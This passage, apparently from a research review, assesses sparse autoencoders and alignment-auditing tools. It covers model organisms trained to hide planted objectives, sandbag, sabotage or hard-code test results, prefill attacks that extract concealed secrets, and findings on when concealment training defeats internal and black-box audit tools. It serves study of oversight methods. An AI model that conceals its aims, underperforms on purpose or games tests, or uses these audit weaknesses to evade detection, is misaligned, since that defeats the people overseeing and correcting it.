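Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the clearest case of a tool that researchers built to understand networks fully and then judged by its performance on tasks. If SAE features are the units a network computes with, a detector built from a few of them should identify the right concept, ignore accidental patterns in its training data, and work on unfamiliar inputs. In 2025 several groups tested this, and simpler methods mostly did better.

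### What reconstruction error misses

Researchers had mainly compared SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct activations. A common score is explained variance:

EV = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x is an activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always outputs the average scores 0.

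Explained variance weights each part of an activation by how much it varies, which may have little to do with how much it matters. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 10 or −10, depending on the language of the prompt. The second is 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and all four combinations are equally common. An SAE that copies the first number and always outputs zero for the second has an average squared error of 1, out of a total variance of 101. It explains 99% of the variance, but its output contains no information about whether the request is harmful.

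A high score also doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. It tested four kinds of SAE, each given the correct number of features. When all features were equally common, three of the four explained roughly 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth, TopK, found 99.9% of the directions.

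The researchers then made some features much more common than others, as they are in real text. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, so explained variance did not show which SAE had found more features. Almost all the features the SAEs found were among the most common. This is a problem for safety work because a feature for something like deceiving a tester would presumably be rare.

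### Detecting a known concept

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried using SAEs to detect when a user is asking for something harmful (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, March 2025). The team trained classifiers on activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model. The 4,046 training examples included harmful requests inside four jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and harmful-looking text with a harmless instruction, such as to count the words. The 3,850 test examples came from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and harmless instructions, so a classifier that had learned only patterns specific to the training set would do badly.

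The team measured AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful example a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. A linear probe on the full activation scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. A classifier using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A classifier using about 20 features fit the training data but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar data, where the team had expected SAEs to have an advantage. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

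The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered AUC by about 0.001 on the training data but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar data. The reconstructions apparently left out information that mattered mainly on the unfamiliar data.

The test had two weaknesses. Since the linear probe was almost perfect, the SAEs could at best have tied with it. The team had also used SAE features to find and remove misleading differences between the datasets before training, which probably helped the linear probe as well. For example, a feature that detected question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless dataset contained questions.

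A broader study makes the result more convincing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets for tasks that ranged from spotting front-page headlines to recognising whether one sentence implies another. They tested whether adding SAE classifiers to five standard kinds of classifier would improve performance. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and then measured it on test data. This avoids counting lucky wins, since two equally good methods would each come first on about half of the datasets by chance.

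With plenty of data, the rule selected an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried conditions that should have favoured SAEs, including as few as two training examples and classes as rare as one in 20. The rule selected SAE classifiers on up to 40 datasets, but average performance still did not improve. The researchers also tested mislabelled data and unfamiliar inputs, such as text in another language. Validation data would have been an unreliable basis for the rule's selection in these tests, so they compared SAE classifiers directly with logistic regression, the standard linear probe. The SAE classifiers performed worse on average.

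Being able to interpret the features helped a little. A classifier for the phrase "living room" relied on eight features, one of which seemed to represent objects used in scientific experiments. When the researchers had another model rank the features by relevance and kept only the best, AUC on unfamiliar data rose by 0.024. But in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers report that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

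### Prompts, vectors and features on AxBench

Researchers want to use features both to detect concepts and to change a model's behaviour. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses on two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts at each of four layers. The concepts came from existing labels of SAE features, which might seem to favour SAEs.

For the detection test, another language model wrote passages with and without each concept, including hard cases in which a related word has a different meaning. The supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept. In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while including the concept in its response. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that gets 0 on any of them gets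 0 overall.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to do both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between two means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
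| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The two SAE rows suggest that much of the failure at detection came from the feature labels. When the researchers ignored the labels and used the training examples to choose a feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so anyone with the same examples could have done nearly as well without examining the model's internals.

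Choosing a better detector didn't improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst steering methods.

Prompting is a very strong baseline for this kind of steering because developers train models to follow instructions. It may be weaker for some safety work. For example, a researcher who wants to know how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test can't simply tell it that there is no test, because saying so could raise suspicion. Still, the difference between two means also beat SAEs, and Anthropic's best vector for suppressing evaluation awareness was a simple contrast of the same kind.

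### A task where SAEs won

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports the opposite ranking on a different problem. The Japanese technology company Rakuten wanted to find personal information, such as names and addresses, in messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained its classifiers on artificial messages, but they had to work on real ones. SAE classifiers missed less personal information in real messages than any classifier trained on raw activations, and Rakuten deployed the SAE classifiers.

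Unlike in the earlier studies, the classifiers had to label each token rather than a whole prompt, much of the text was in Japanese, and the SAE had fewer features relative to activation size. Goodfire suspects that large SAEs split concepts too finely for small training sets. In a separate comparison by language, on data similar to the training data, SAEs did better on Japanese and mixed text but not on English alone. That comparison used different SAEs, and the Japanese one also used a different version of the underlying model, so language may not explain the whole difference.

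The strongest baseline was a much smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task. It matched the SAE classifier when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens, and beat it when covering half of them was enough. Goodfire argues that a company can train an SAE once and then add classifiers for new rules at almost no extra cost. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has an interest in the result, but it published the comparison with the fine-tuned model, which weakens its case.

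### Discovering an unknown one

All these tasks involve detecting a concept that somebody has already named and collected examples of, which favours a probe trained on those examples. SAEs need no labels, so they might do better at finding concepts that nobody has thought of.

The standard example comes from Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They asked Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. If the model got at least two facts right, they classed the entity as known, and if it got everything wrong, as unknown. For each SAE feature they computed

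s = (share of known entities that activate it) − (share of unknown entities that activate it)

and looked for features with a high score on all four types of entity. A feature active on 90% of known players and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.8 for players, but if it scores only 0.1 for songs, then 0.1 is its overall score. The best features were surprisingly general. One responded to names the model knew, such as "12 Angry Men", and another to names it didn't, such as "20 Angry Men". (The search for the second kind reverses the subtraction.)

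The features also affected the model's behavior. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smaller chat model, it refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. The same intervention could make it refuse to discuss a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature could make it invent facts about a player who didn't exist. As a control, they also steered with ten random SAE features.

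This is good evidence that the model represents something about the limits of its own knowledge, which would be useful for reducing hallucinations. It is weaker evidence that SAEs can reveal things researchers weren't already looking for. The published search used entities that the researchers had already sorted into known and unknown. They could also have used those labels to train a probe or to subtract one group's mean activation from the other's, so we can't tell from this search how much the SAE contributed to the discovery.

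Researchers should also compare learned features with simpler methods for discovery. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the question-mark problem using only linear probes. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets by training an ordinary probe and reading the texts that activated it most. A fair test would count how many true and unexpected findings people make with each tool in a fixed time. Auditing games do roughly this for hidden flaws.

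### Would a random network pass?

Beating a baseline on a task shows that a method is useful, but not that its explanation of the network is right. To catch "dead salmon" findings, Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on networks with random weights. If T is the score on the trained network and a researcher repeats the analysis on B random ones, then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

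With 20 random networks, none of which reaches T, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 it is about 0.01.

They applied this test to BERT, an older language model from Google, using probes to predict whether film reviews were positive. Probes on every layer easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only those on the middle layers passed the test.

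A random network can do this well because it still receives the words. If "wonderful" and "dreadful" enter as different lists of numbers, they usually remain different after several random transformations, so the probe can learn to tell them apart. In another experiment, the researchers predicted the coordinates of places from a small model's activations. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and they still explained 38% after passing through a full stack of random layers. The trained model's last layers explained more, so training had added some geographical structure, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

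The right control depends on the claim. Randomising the whole network tests whether training matters. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the later layers tests whether those layers add anything. Shuffling the labels shows how well a probe can do when there is nothing to learn. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting uncertainty as well, for instance by repeating the analysis on different samples of data.

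A detector can fail the random-network test and still be useful. If a probe on a random network caught every harmful request, a developer could use it, although counting words would probably take less compute. The test matters when someone claims that the trained network computes or uses the concept. For a detector, AxBench's word-count baseline is more relevant. However, Méloux and colleagues warn that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false discoveries if it has no control and no estimate of uncertainty.

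Korznikov and colleagues applied a related control to SAEs themselves, training them on real activations while keeping some parts at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on standard measures, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the features were, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits.

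These results cast more doubt on the benchmarks than on the SAEs. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A direction can satisfy this rule and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a second, learned direction. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of the smaller Gemma model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So this SAE could learn a great deal while staying "close to random".

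A completely random dictionary does much worse on at least one kind of task. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) tested how well features help match corresponding items in areas such as formal mathematics, and between languages. The researchers replaced the SAE's encoder with a random one that had the same 131,072 features and the same sparsity. The trained SAE did significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons, and the random one did worse than the raw activations in all 17. The researchers had set the criteria for success in advance, which makes the result more persuasive. So SAEs do learn real structure, even though several standard measures barely detect it.

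### Newer SAEs and better benchmarks

The most direct reply to AxBench came in May 2026. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled SAE features with the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, they checked which feature was most active on posts tagged "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches between features and tags. On several of the sites, steering with these features scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench, but still lower than prompting.

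This shows that poor labels made SAEs look worse at steering than they are, as they did for detection. But Jørgensen and Hansen chose concepts that had a good feature, whereas a safety researcher usually starts with a concept and needs a feature for it. If only 50 features out of 131,000 steered well, their method could still produce a good average. They describe this kind of steering as controlled damage to the model and see more use for it in research than in products.

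It is hard to say whether newer kinds of SAE are better, because the benchmarks are unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the most widely used collection of tests. One test removes the features most relevant to one concept and checks whether probes for related concepts still work. At one common setting, the same SAE scored 0.094 on average, but two SAEs' scores would have to differ by 0.083 to show with confidence that one was better. At another setting, scores on this test and a second one fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

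The most reliable test was based on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. On that test, a difference of less than 0.01 between two SAEs can be meaningful. However, Chanin also compared four variants of Matryoshka SAEs, a newer design that Smith and colleagues had considered promising. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants clearly larger than expected by chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Developers who choose a design by its score on most of the non-reconstruction measures may be choosing at random.

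Matryoshka SAEs also did no better than two of the other three designs at finding the features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. Smith and colleagues were also pessimistic about transcoders, the related tool used in circuit tracing, but they tested only SAEs. Transcoders are mainly meant to show how features combine, which concept-detection scores don't measure.

The 2026 results show that well-chosen SAE features can steer and detect better than the 2025 comparisons suggested. Even so, someone who can write a prompt or collect labelled examples should still normally start with those.

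### Does a failed tool mean a failed strategy?

Even a perfect SAE could lose to a linear probe, which simply draws a line between two sets of examples. The loss therefore isn't enough to show that full reverse engineering is unproductive, even though SAEs are its most popular tool. Suppose harmful intent isn't one of the model's own features, and the best way to detect it is to add up weak evidence from 200 of them. A linear probe can use all 200, but a classifier limited to 20 can't, even if every feature is exactly right. Smith and colleagues list this among several possible explanations of their result, along with the possibility that their SAEs failed to learn the concepts, and they think the truth is a mixture.

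Two findings count more heavily against SAEs as a tool for full understanding, because neither depends on that limit. The probe lost 0.048 of AUC when it had to work from reconstructions. On the artificial data, the SAEs missed most of the features even though the researchers had built the activations to match the assumptions behind SAEs. A method that misses rare features and discards relevant information can't yet provide a complete account of a network, so it fails the ambitious standard whether or not a probe does better.

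The SAE results are weaker evidence against the whole strategy than against SAEs themselves. Weight-sparse models, weight decomposition and the direct study of neurons don't rely on SAEs, so these results hardly bear on them. But advocates of these methods do have to explain why their measures of progress will be better guides than reconstruction error was.

The earlier comparison of strategies gave the ambitious programme an illustrative 20% chance of success if it had enough time. Suppose SAEs had a 60% chance of losing these contests if the programme was going to succeed, and a 90% chance if it was going to fail. The losses then lower the programme's chance of success from 1 in 5 to 1 in 7. With a 30% chance of enough time, success would now have to be worth about 23 times as much as the pragmatic alternative, up from 17. Someone who thinks even good SAEs would have lost should lower their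 estimate less, and someone who considered SAEs the programme's best hope should lower it more.

Smith and colleagues stopped giving priority to basic SAE research but continued to use SAEs to explore puzzling behaviour and check datasets. They recommend that researchers who continue to improve SAEs pick a known flaw, work out why it occurs, and test whether a change fixes it, instead of trying to lower reconstruction error.

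## Do tools that look inside a model help auditors find hidden flaws?

Tools that look inside a model have helped auditors find some hidden flaws, but the best prompting methods have usually helped more. The internal tools seemed most useful on models whose training had left unusually readable traces, and they added nothing in a 2026 test on behaviour that nobody had trained into the model. Nearly all the evidence comes from auditing games.

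### How to build a game

Researchers usually plant the flaw in a game's model organism in one of two ways. They can train the model on chat transcripts in which an assistant shows the flaw, or on synthetic documents that describe the flaw, until the model starts to behave as described. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *AuditBench*. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. For each flaw, they trained some versions of the model on 40,000 documents describing invented tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the flaw, and others on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the flaw.

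Models that learn a flaw this way often admit it when asked, which makes the audit too easy. The researchers therefore used adversarial prompts to extract confessions from the models, rewrote the confessions to remove anything revealing, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. They then checked that each model still showed its flaw in situations meant to bring it out, and that it seldom admitted the flaw on prompts it hadn't seen in training.

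The scoring rules can make an auditing game much harder or easier. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a strict version from AISI. A red team of three or four people built a set of models, and a blue team of the same size had to say which ones were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. To win outright, the blue team had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to every model that was sandbagging and no more than 50% to any that wasn't. It also had to support every accusation with evidence that scored at least 4 out of 7 for legibility.

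AuditBench is more lenient, because its investigator submits ten guesses about the flaw and needs only one to be correct. That is fine for comparing tools, but a developer would soon stop listening to a real auditor who raised nine false alarms for every true one.

### The game that three of four teams won

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025). They gave a model the hidden objective of pleasing reward models, the automated judges that score a model's answers during training. They planted the objective with synthetic documents, then trained the model further to conceal it. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three found it. SAEs were among the techniques available. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg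 and colleagues credit the teams' success to inspecting active features.

Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, since three successes out of four are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. It is also hard to tell how much the SAEs contributed because, according to Google DeepMind, some solutions in this game amounted to a search for suspicious documents.

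People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore replaced them with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an investigator agent that chats with the model, searches its training data and uses interpretability tools. In one run, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then asked the model for advice about a trip to Switzerland, and the model told it to pack bottled water.

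This agent solved the game in 13% of its runs under realistic conditions. It tended to get stuck on an early idea, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had another process combine their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to solving the game. However, Anthropic had developed the agent on the same game, so these rates may not hold for other models.

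A second agent, which holds hundreds of conversations at once, found 7 of 10 flaws that researchers had planted in other test models. It also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read.

Conversation reveals even more when a model doesn't try to hide its aims. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), three models had learned to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and didn't accuse either of two harmless models. This suggests that Anthropic's audits would catch open sabotage, but it is little evidence that they would catch a model that conceals its aims.

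### Reading a secret or getting the model to write it

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, studied a narrower problem that makes it easier to see when each method works. They trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying knowing it. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Another follows an instruction written in Base64, a simple encoding, but won't reveal it. The third answers as though the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) and denies knowing the user's gender. The auditor, a smaller model, was told what kind of secret to look for and had to guess the secret.

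The strongest black-box methods change who writes each part of the conversation. In a prefill attack, the researcher writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. In a related method, the model writes the user's next message. A model trained to keep a secret only when it speaks as the assistant may reveal it when it writes as the user.

The white-box methods look for the secret in the activations. The logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the model's last matrix to it, which gives the tokens the model would favour if it had to answer at that point. The researchers also listed active SAE features. Many features are active on almost any text, so they ranked them with a score that favours rare ones:

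score = (mean activation) × log(1/d)

Here d is the share of ordinary text on which the feature is active. With a mean activation of 2, a feature active on half of all text scores about 1.4, and one active on a thousandth of it scores about 13.8.

When the auditor saw the model's replies to ordinary requests, both white-box methods improved its guesses in most settings. The same information from the original model, before it was trained to have the secret, generally didn't help, so the tools were detecting something that the training had added.

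When the researchers asked for the secret outright, prefilling and writing the user's message revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. The white-box tools also helped, but less. Almost nothing revealed the secret word, though prefilling worked better when the researchers asked for the word in another language, because training had mainly suppressed the English one.

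The white-box tools did worse on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret, and these tools can read only what the model is computing at that moment. For example, a model has to represent gold to give hints about it, but not to say "I can't tell you." An auditor with white-box tools should therefore give the model a task that requires the secret, rather than ask about it.

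Cywiński and colleagues also found a problem in an earlier draft of their work. They had trained their first secret-word models on little except the secret, which biased the models' activations towards it so strongly that the white-box tools seemed unrealistically good. For the final version, they added at least ten unrelated chat examples to the training data for every example about the secret.

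### Thirteen set-ups on 56 models

AuditBench is the broadest comparison of tools so far. It uses models with 14 different planted flaws, which range from flattering every user to subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each flaw comes in four versions, combining two ways of planting it (documents or transcripts) with two ways of teaching the model to conceal it. The milder concealment training only has the model imitate answers from which confessions of the flaw have been removed, while the stronger kind also penalises the original confessions.

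The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one extra tool. It investigated every model 16 times with each set-up. These are the overall success rates that Sheshadri and colleagues give for chat, the black-box tools and one white-box tool:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
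| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering as a chatbot. The helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them all and passes the results to the investigator. Without this help, the same three methods added nothing.

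The researchers tested five white-box tools: SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering vector, and activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations. On models with document-trained flaws and milder concealment training, these tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On transcript-trained models with the same concealment training, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. After the stronger concealment training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

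Over all 56 models, these gains and losses roughly cancel out, but honesty steering's poor results hide a modest benefit from the other four white-box tools. Judging from the figures, those four averaged about 3 points above plain chat, still far behind the methods that used a helper.

The black-box lead is less general than it appears in the table. Text completion with a helper succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of runs in the two document-trained groups, so its overall rate of 58.0% implies only about 31% on transcript-trained models. The document-trained models had read thousands of reports about PRISM-4's behaviour, so they may well produce another such report when they continue a document. A model that acquired its flaw through another kind of training might have no similar text to reproduce.

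The hardest group of models combined transcripts with the stronger concealment training. In this group, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat. If dangerous future models resemble this group, none of these tools is much use yet.

### Why good evidence doesn't always help

A tool can produce accurate evidence without improving the investigation. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The agent doing the investigation has to use the tool, notice the relevant part of its output and form the right hypothesis from it. For example, if a tool's output is informative 90% of the time, but the agent uses the tool in a third of its runs and interprets informative output correctly half the time, the tool will lead to the right answer in only 15% of runs.

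All three steps failed in practice. The investigator never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Honesty steering often made models report faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time following these up. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE listed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the flaw. The investigator also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described a model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the investigator mistook this for flattery.

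Internal tools sometimes helped. On one version of a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the flaw in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAEs and 14 with activation oracles. However, it found the flaw in 15 runs with prefilling and 15 using text completion with a helper, and neither method looks inside the model. For models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, none of the internal tools helped. Having the model write the user's message worked in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

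Haiku 4.5 is a weak investigator by late-2026 standards, and a stronger one would probably use more of the evidence. That could improve results with either kind of tool. The improvement would be smaller for black-box methods if the helper mainly makes up for the investigator's poor prompts, since a strong agent could write good prompts itself.

### Traces of the training

Researchers' results with internal tools also depend on how the flaw got into the model. The clearest demonstration is in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran a model before and after fine-tuning on the same 10,000 passages of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in its activations at each of the first five tokens:

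δ = mean of (h_after − h_before)

This average often revealed the topic of the fine-tuning, although it would have contained almost no information about that topic if fine-tuning had changed only how the model handles it. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When the researchers translated its average difference into tokens, they got words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Across 33 models, an agent with this kind of information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

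The probable cause is a kind of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its errors by favouring baking in every context, and nothing in the training discourages this. When Minder and colleagues removed this constant bias, the model got worse on its fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Adding unrelated examples to the training data mostly prevented the bias, because the bias caused errors on those examples. In some cases, however, the model learned the intended flaw less well.

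Szablewski and colleagues found that the simple fix these results suggest for unrealistic model organisms isn't reliable. They trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. If a tool's success depended only on how strong the quirk was, the seven methods should have given similar results.

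The best and worst methods usually differed widely in performance, and the ranking of methods changed from one quirk to another. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made activation oracles much less accurate in two of eight comparisons and much more accurate in two others, with little change in the remaining four.

More realistic training often made the quirks harder to read. In one method, the researchers rebuilt part of the model's original post-training with the quirk included from the start, and quirks in the resulting models were usually among the hardest to read. In another, they trained a clean model from a different family on a quirky model's answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these student models, compared with 41.1% in models that had learned it directly, possibly because the students learned from text in another model's normal style and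 never saw the odd documents or transcripts that had created the quirk.

The best scores generally required a comparison with the model before the quirk was added. A developer can compare a new model with an earlier version, but the two will also differ in thousands of harmless ways. The models had only about a billion parameters and the quirks had nothing to do with safety, so the exact rates mean little for frontier models. The large spread matters more, because it shows that a tool's score on one set of model organisms can be mostly luck.

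Crude training may also distort the comparison in the other direction, by making internal tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 models from Pando, a public collection of models that hide a decision rule, such as when to buy a car. The released versions had lost some of their general ability to chat, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original model's. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most, though this is only a correlation.

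The same researchers propose repairing a model organism by blending its weights with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_flawed

On one test model, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 didn't make the flaw noticeably rarer, and it moved the model's other abilities back towards the original model's. At 0.6 and below, the flaw became too rare for the researchers' purposes.

They then built 163 models, each with one of three medical biases, and had an agent audit them. Three internal tools helped the agent recognise models that recommended low doses for Asian patients, but steering lowered its score by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5 for models that treated young patients too aggressively. Without internal tools, the agent's success closely tracked how often a model mentioned the bias in its chain of thought, with a correlation of 0.79, so an auditor has much less need for these tools when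 the model writes down its reason.

### Behaviour that nobody trained in

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of artificial flaws by studying odd behaviour that arose on its own. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI agent look for surprising answers. The agent then made various edits to the prompt and measured whether the behaviour changed.

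In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the output range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the actual range is 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

The researchers used such experiments to test three tools for looking inside a model: SAEs, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders (NLAs). A second agent read the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. It could consult one of the tools up to five times. A useful account of why a model did something should improve these estimates.

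None of the three tools improved the agent's results, although all of them had helped in earlier auditing games. This held for both target models and for investigators from three companies. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but the results still did not improve. The tools' output changed the agent's answers, but it misled the agent about as much as it helped.

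Karvonen and colleagues have a convincing explanation for the contrast. A planted flaw often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation. If a model represents "gold" while discussing the weather, an auditor can guess that gold is the secret. In the case of the misleading names, the cause was already in the prompt. An internal tool might report that the model was representing both the names and the range of numbers, but a reader of the conversation would expect that, and still wouldn't know that one caused the other. For edits that changed the behaviour, the NLAs' descriptions explicitly stated a cause only 0.6% of the time.

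Internal tools could still be useful on natural flaws despite this result. Anyone with access to the model could have tried each edit, but auditors most need internal tools for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model detected a test without revealing it in its output. The agent could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come too close to running the experiment. Most of the behaviours were ordinary mistakes or quirks, and the models weren't concealing them.

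The experiment's result gives advocates of full reverse engineering an argument. Activations alone may not contain enough information about causes, so researchers would have to study weights or circuits to find them. Or the information may be there, and better tools could extract it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it didn't include any circuit-based tool.

Natural flaws may be easier to find than planted ones in other respects. Nobody has trained the model to hide them, and they often appear in its answers or written reasoning. But a flaw that developed over a long training process may be spread more widely through the network, and the auditor may have no clean earlier version of the model for comparison. The auditor also doesn't know whether the model has a flaw, while an investigator in AuditBench knows that every model has one. Researchers don't yet know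 which of these effects is larger, so a high score in an auditing game is weak evidence that the same method would find a real flaw.

### What internal access adds

Tools that look inside a model have added the most to audits when a flaw affected the model's activations even on unrelated text, when the auditor could compare the model with its original version, or when the task forced the model to use its secret. They have added little when the model could refuse without representing the secret in its activations, or when the cause was already visible in the conversation. Prompting methods take fewer resources and are easier to interpret, so an auditor should normally try prefilled answers and large batches of varied prompts first.

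Internal tools are still worth developing. Prefilling works because today's models conceal information inconsistently, and Cywiński and colleagues caution that it may not work on models that conceal information more robustly. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was already insufficient to identify the sandbagging models in AISI's game.

The comparisons so far also don't measure how much internal tools add once an auditor already has the best prompting methods, which is what a developer with full access would most like to know. AuditBench added only one tool at a time to ordinary chat, and its success rates don't show how much the tools overlap. Even a tool that does worse overall can catch flaws that others miss, so an internal tool that found only one flaw in ten would be well worth using if prompting missed that one. With chat alone, the investigator identified a model's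 excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but its habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. With Petri's results, it identified the first flaw in 37 runs and the second in 41.

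## Can internal activity be translated into reliable text?

Most interpretability tools give an auditor a list of features or tokens to interpret. Several newer ones describe the contents of an activation in words. These descriptions often lead auditors toward the right answer, but they also contain many false details, and researchers have only rough ways of telling which parts to believe.

This work fits neither strategy neatly. A reader might learn from a description that a model represents its user as a native Russian speaker, but not which components produced that representation or how the model will use it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed natural language autoencoders (NLAs) at Anthropic, call the model that writes the descriptions "fundamentally a black box", so reading them isn't reverse engineering. It isn't purely pragmatic either, because developers train these tools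 on general goals, such as predicting text or rebuilding activations, rather than on a safety task. The goal for NLAs is low reconstruction error, which Google DeepMind's team regretted pursuing with sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

### Asking an oracle

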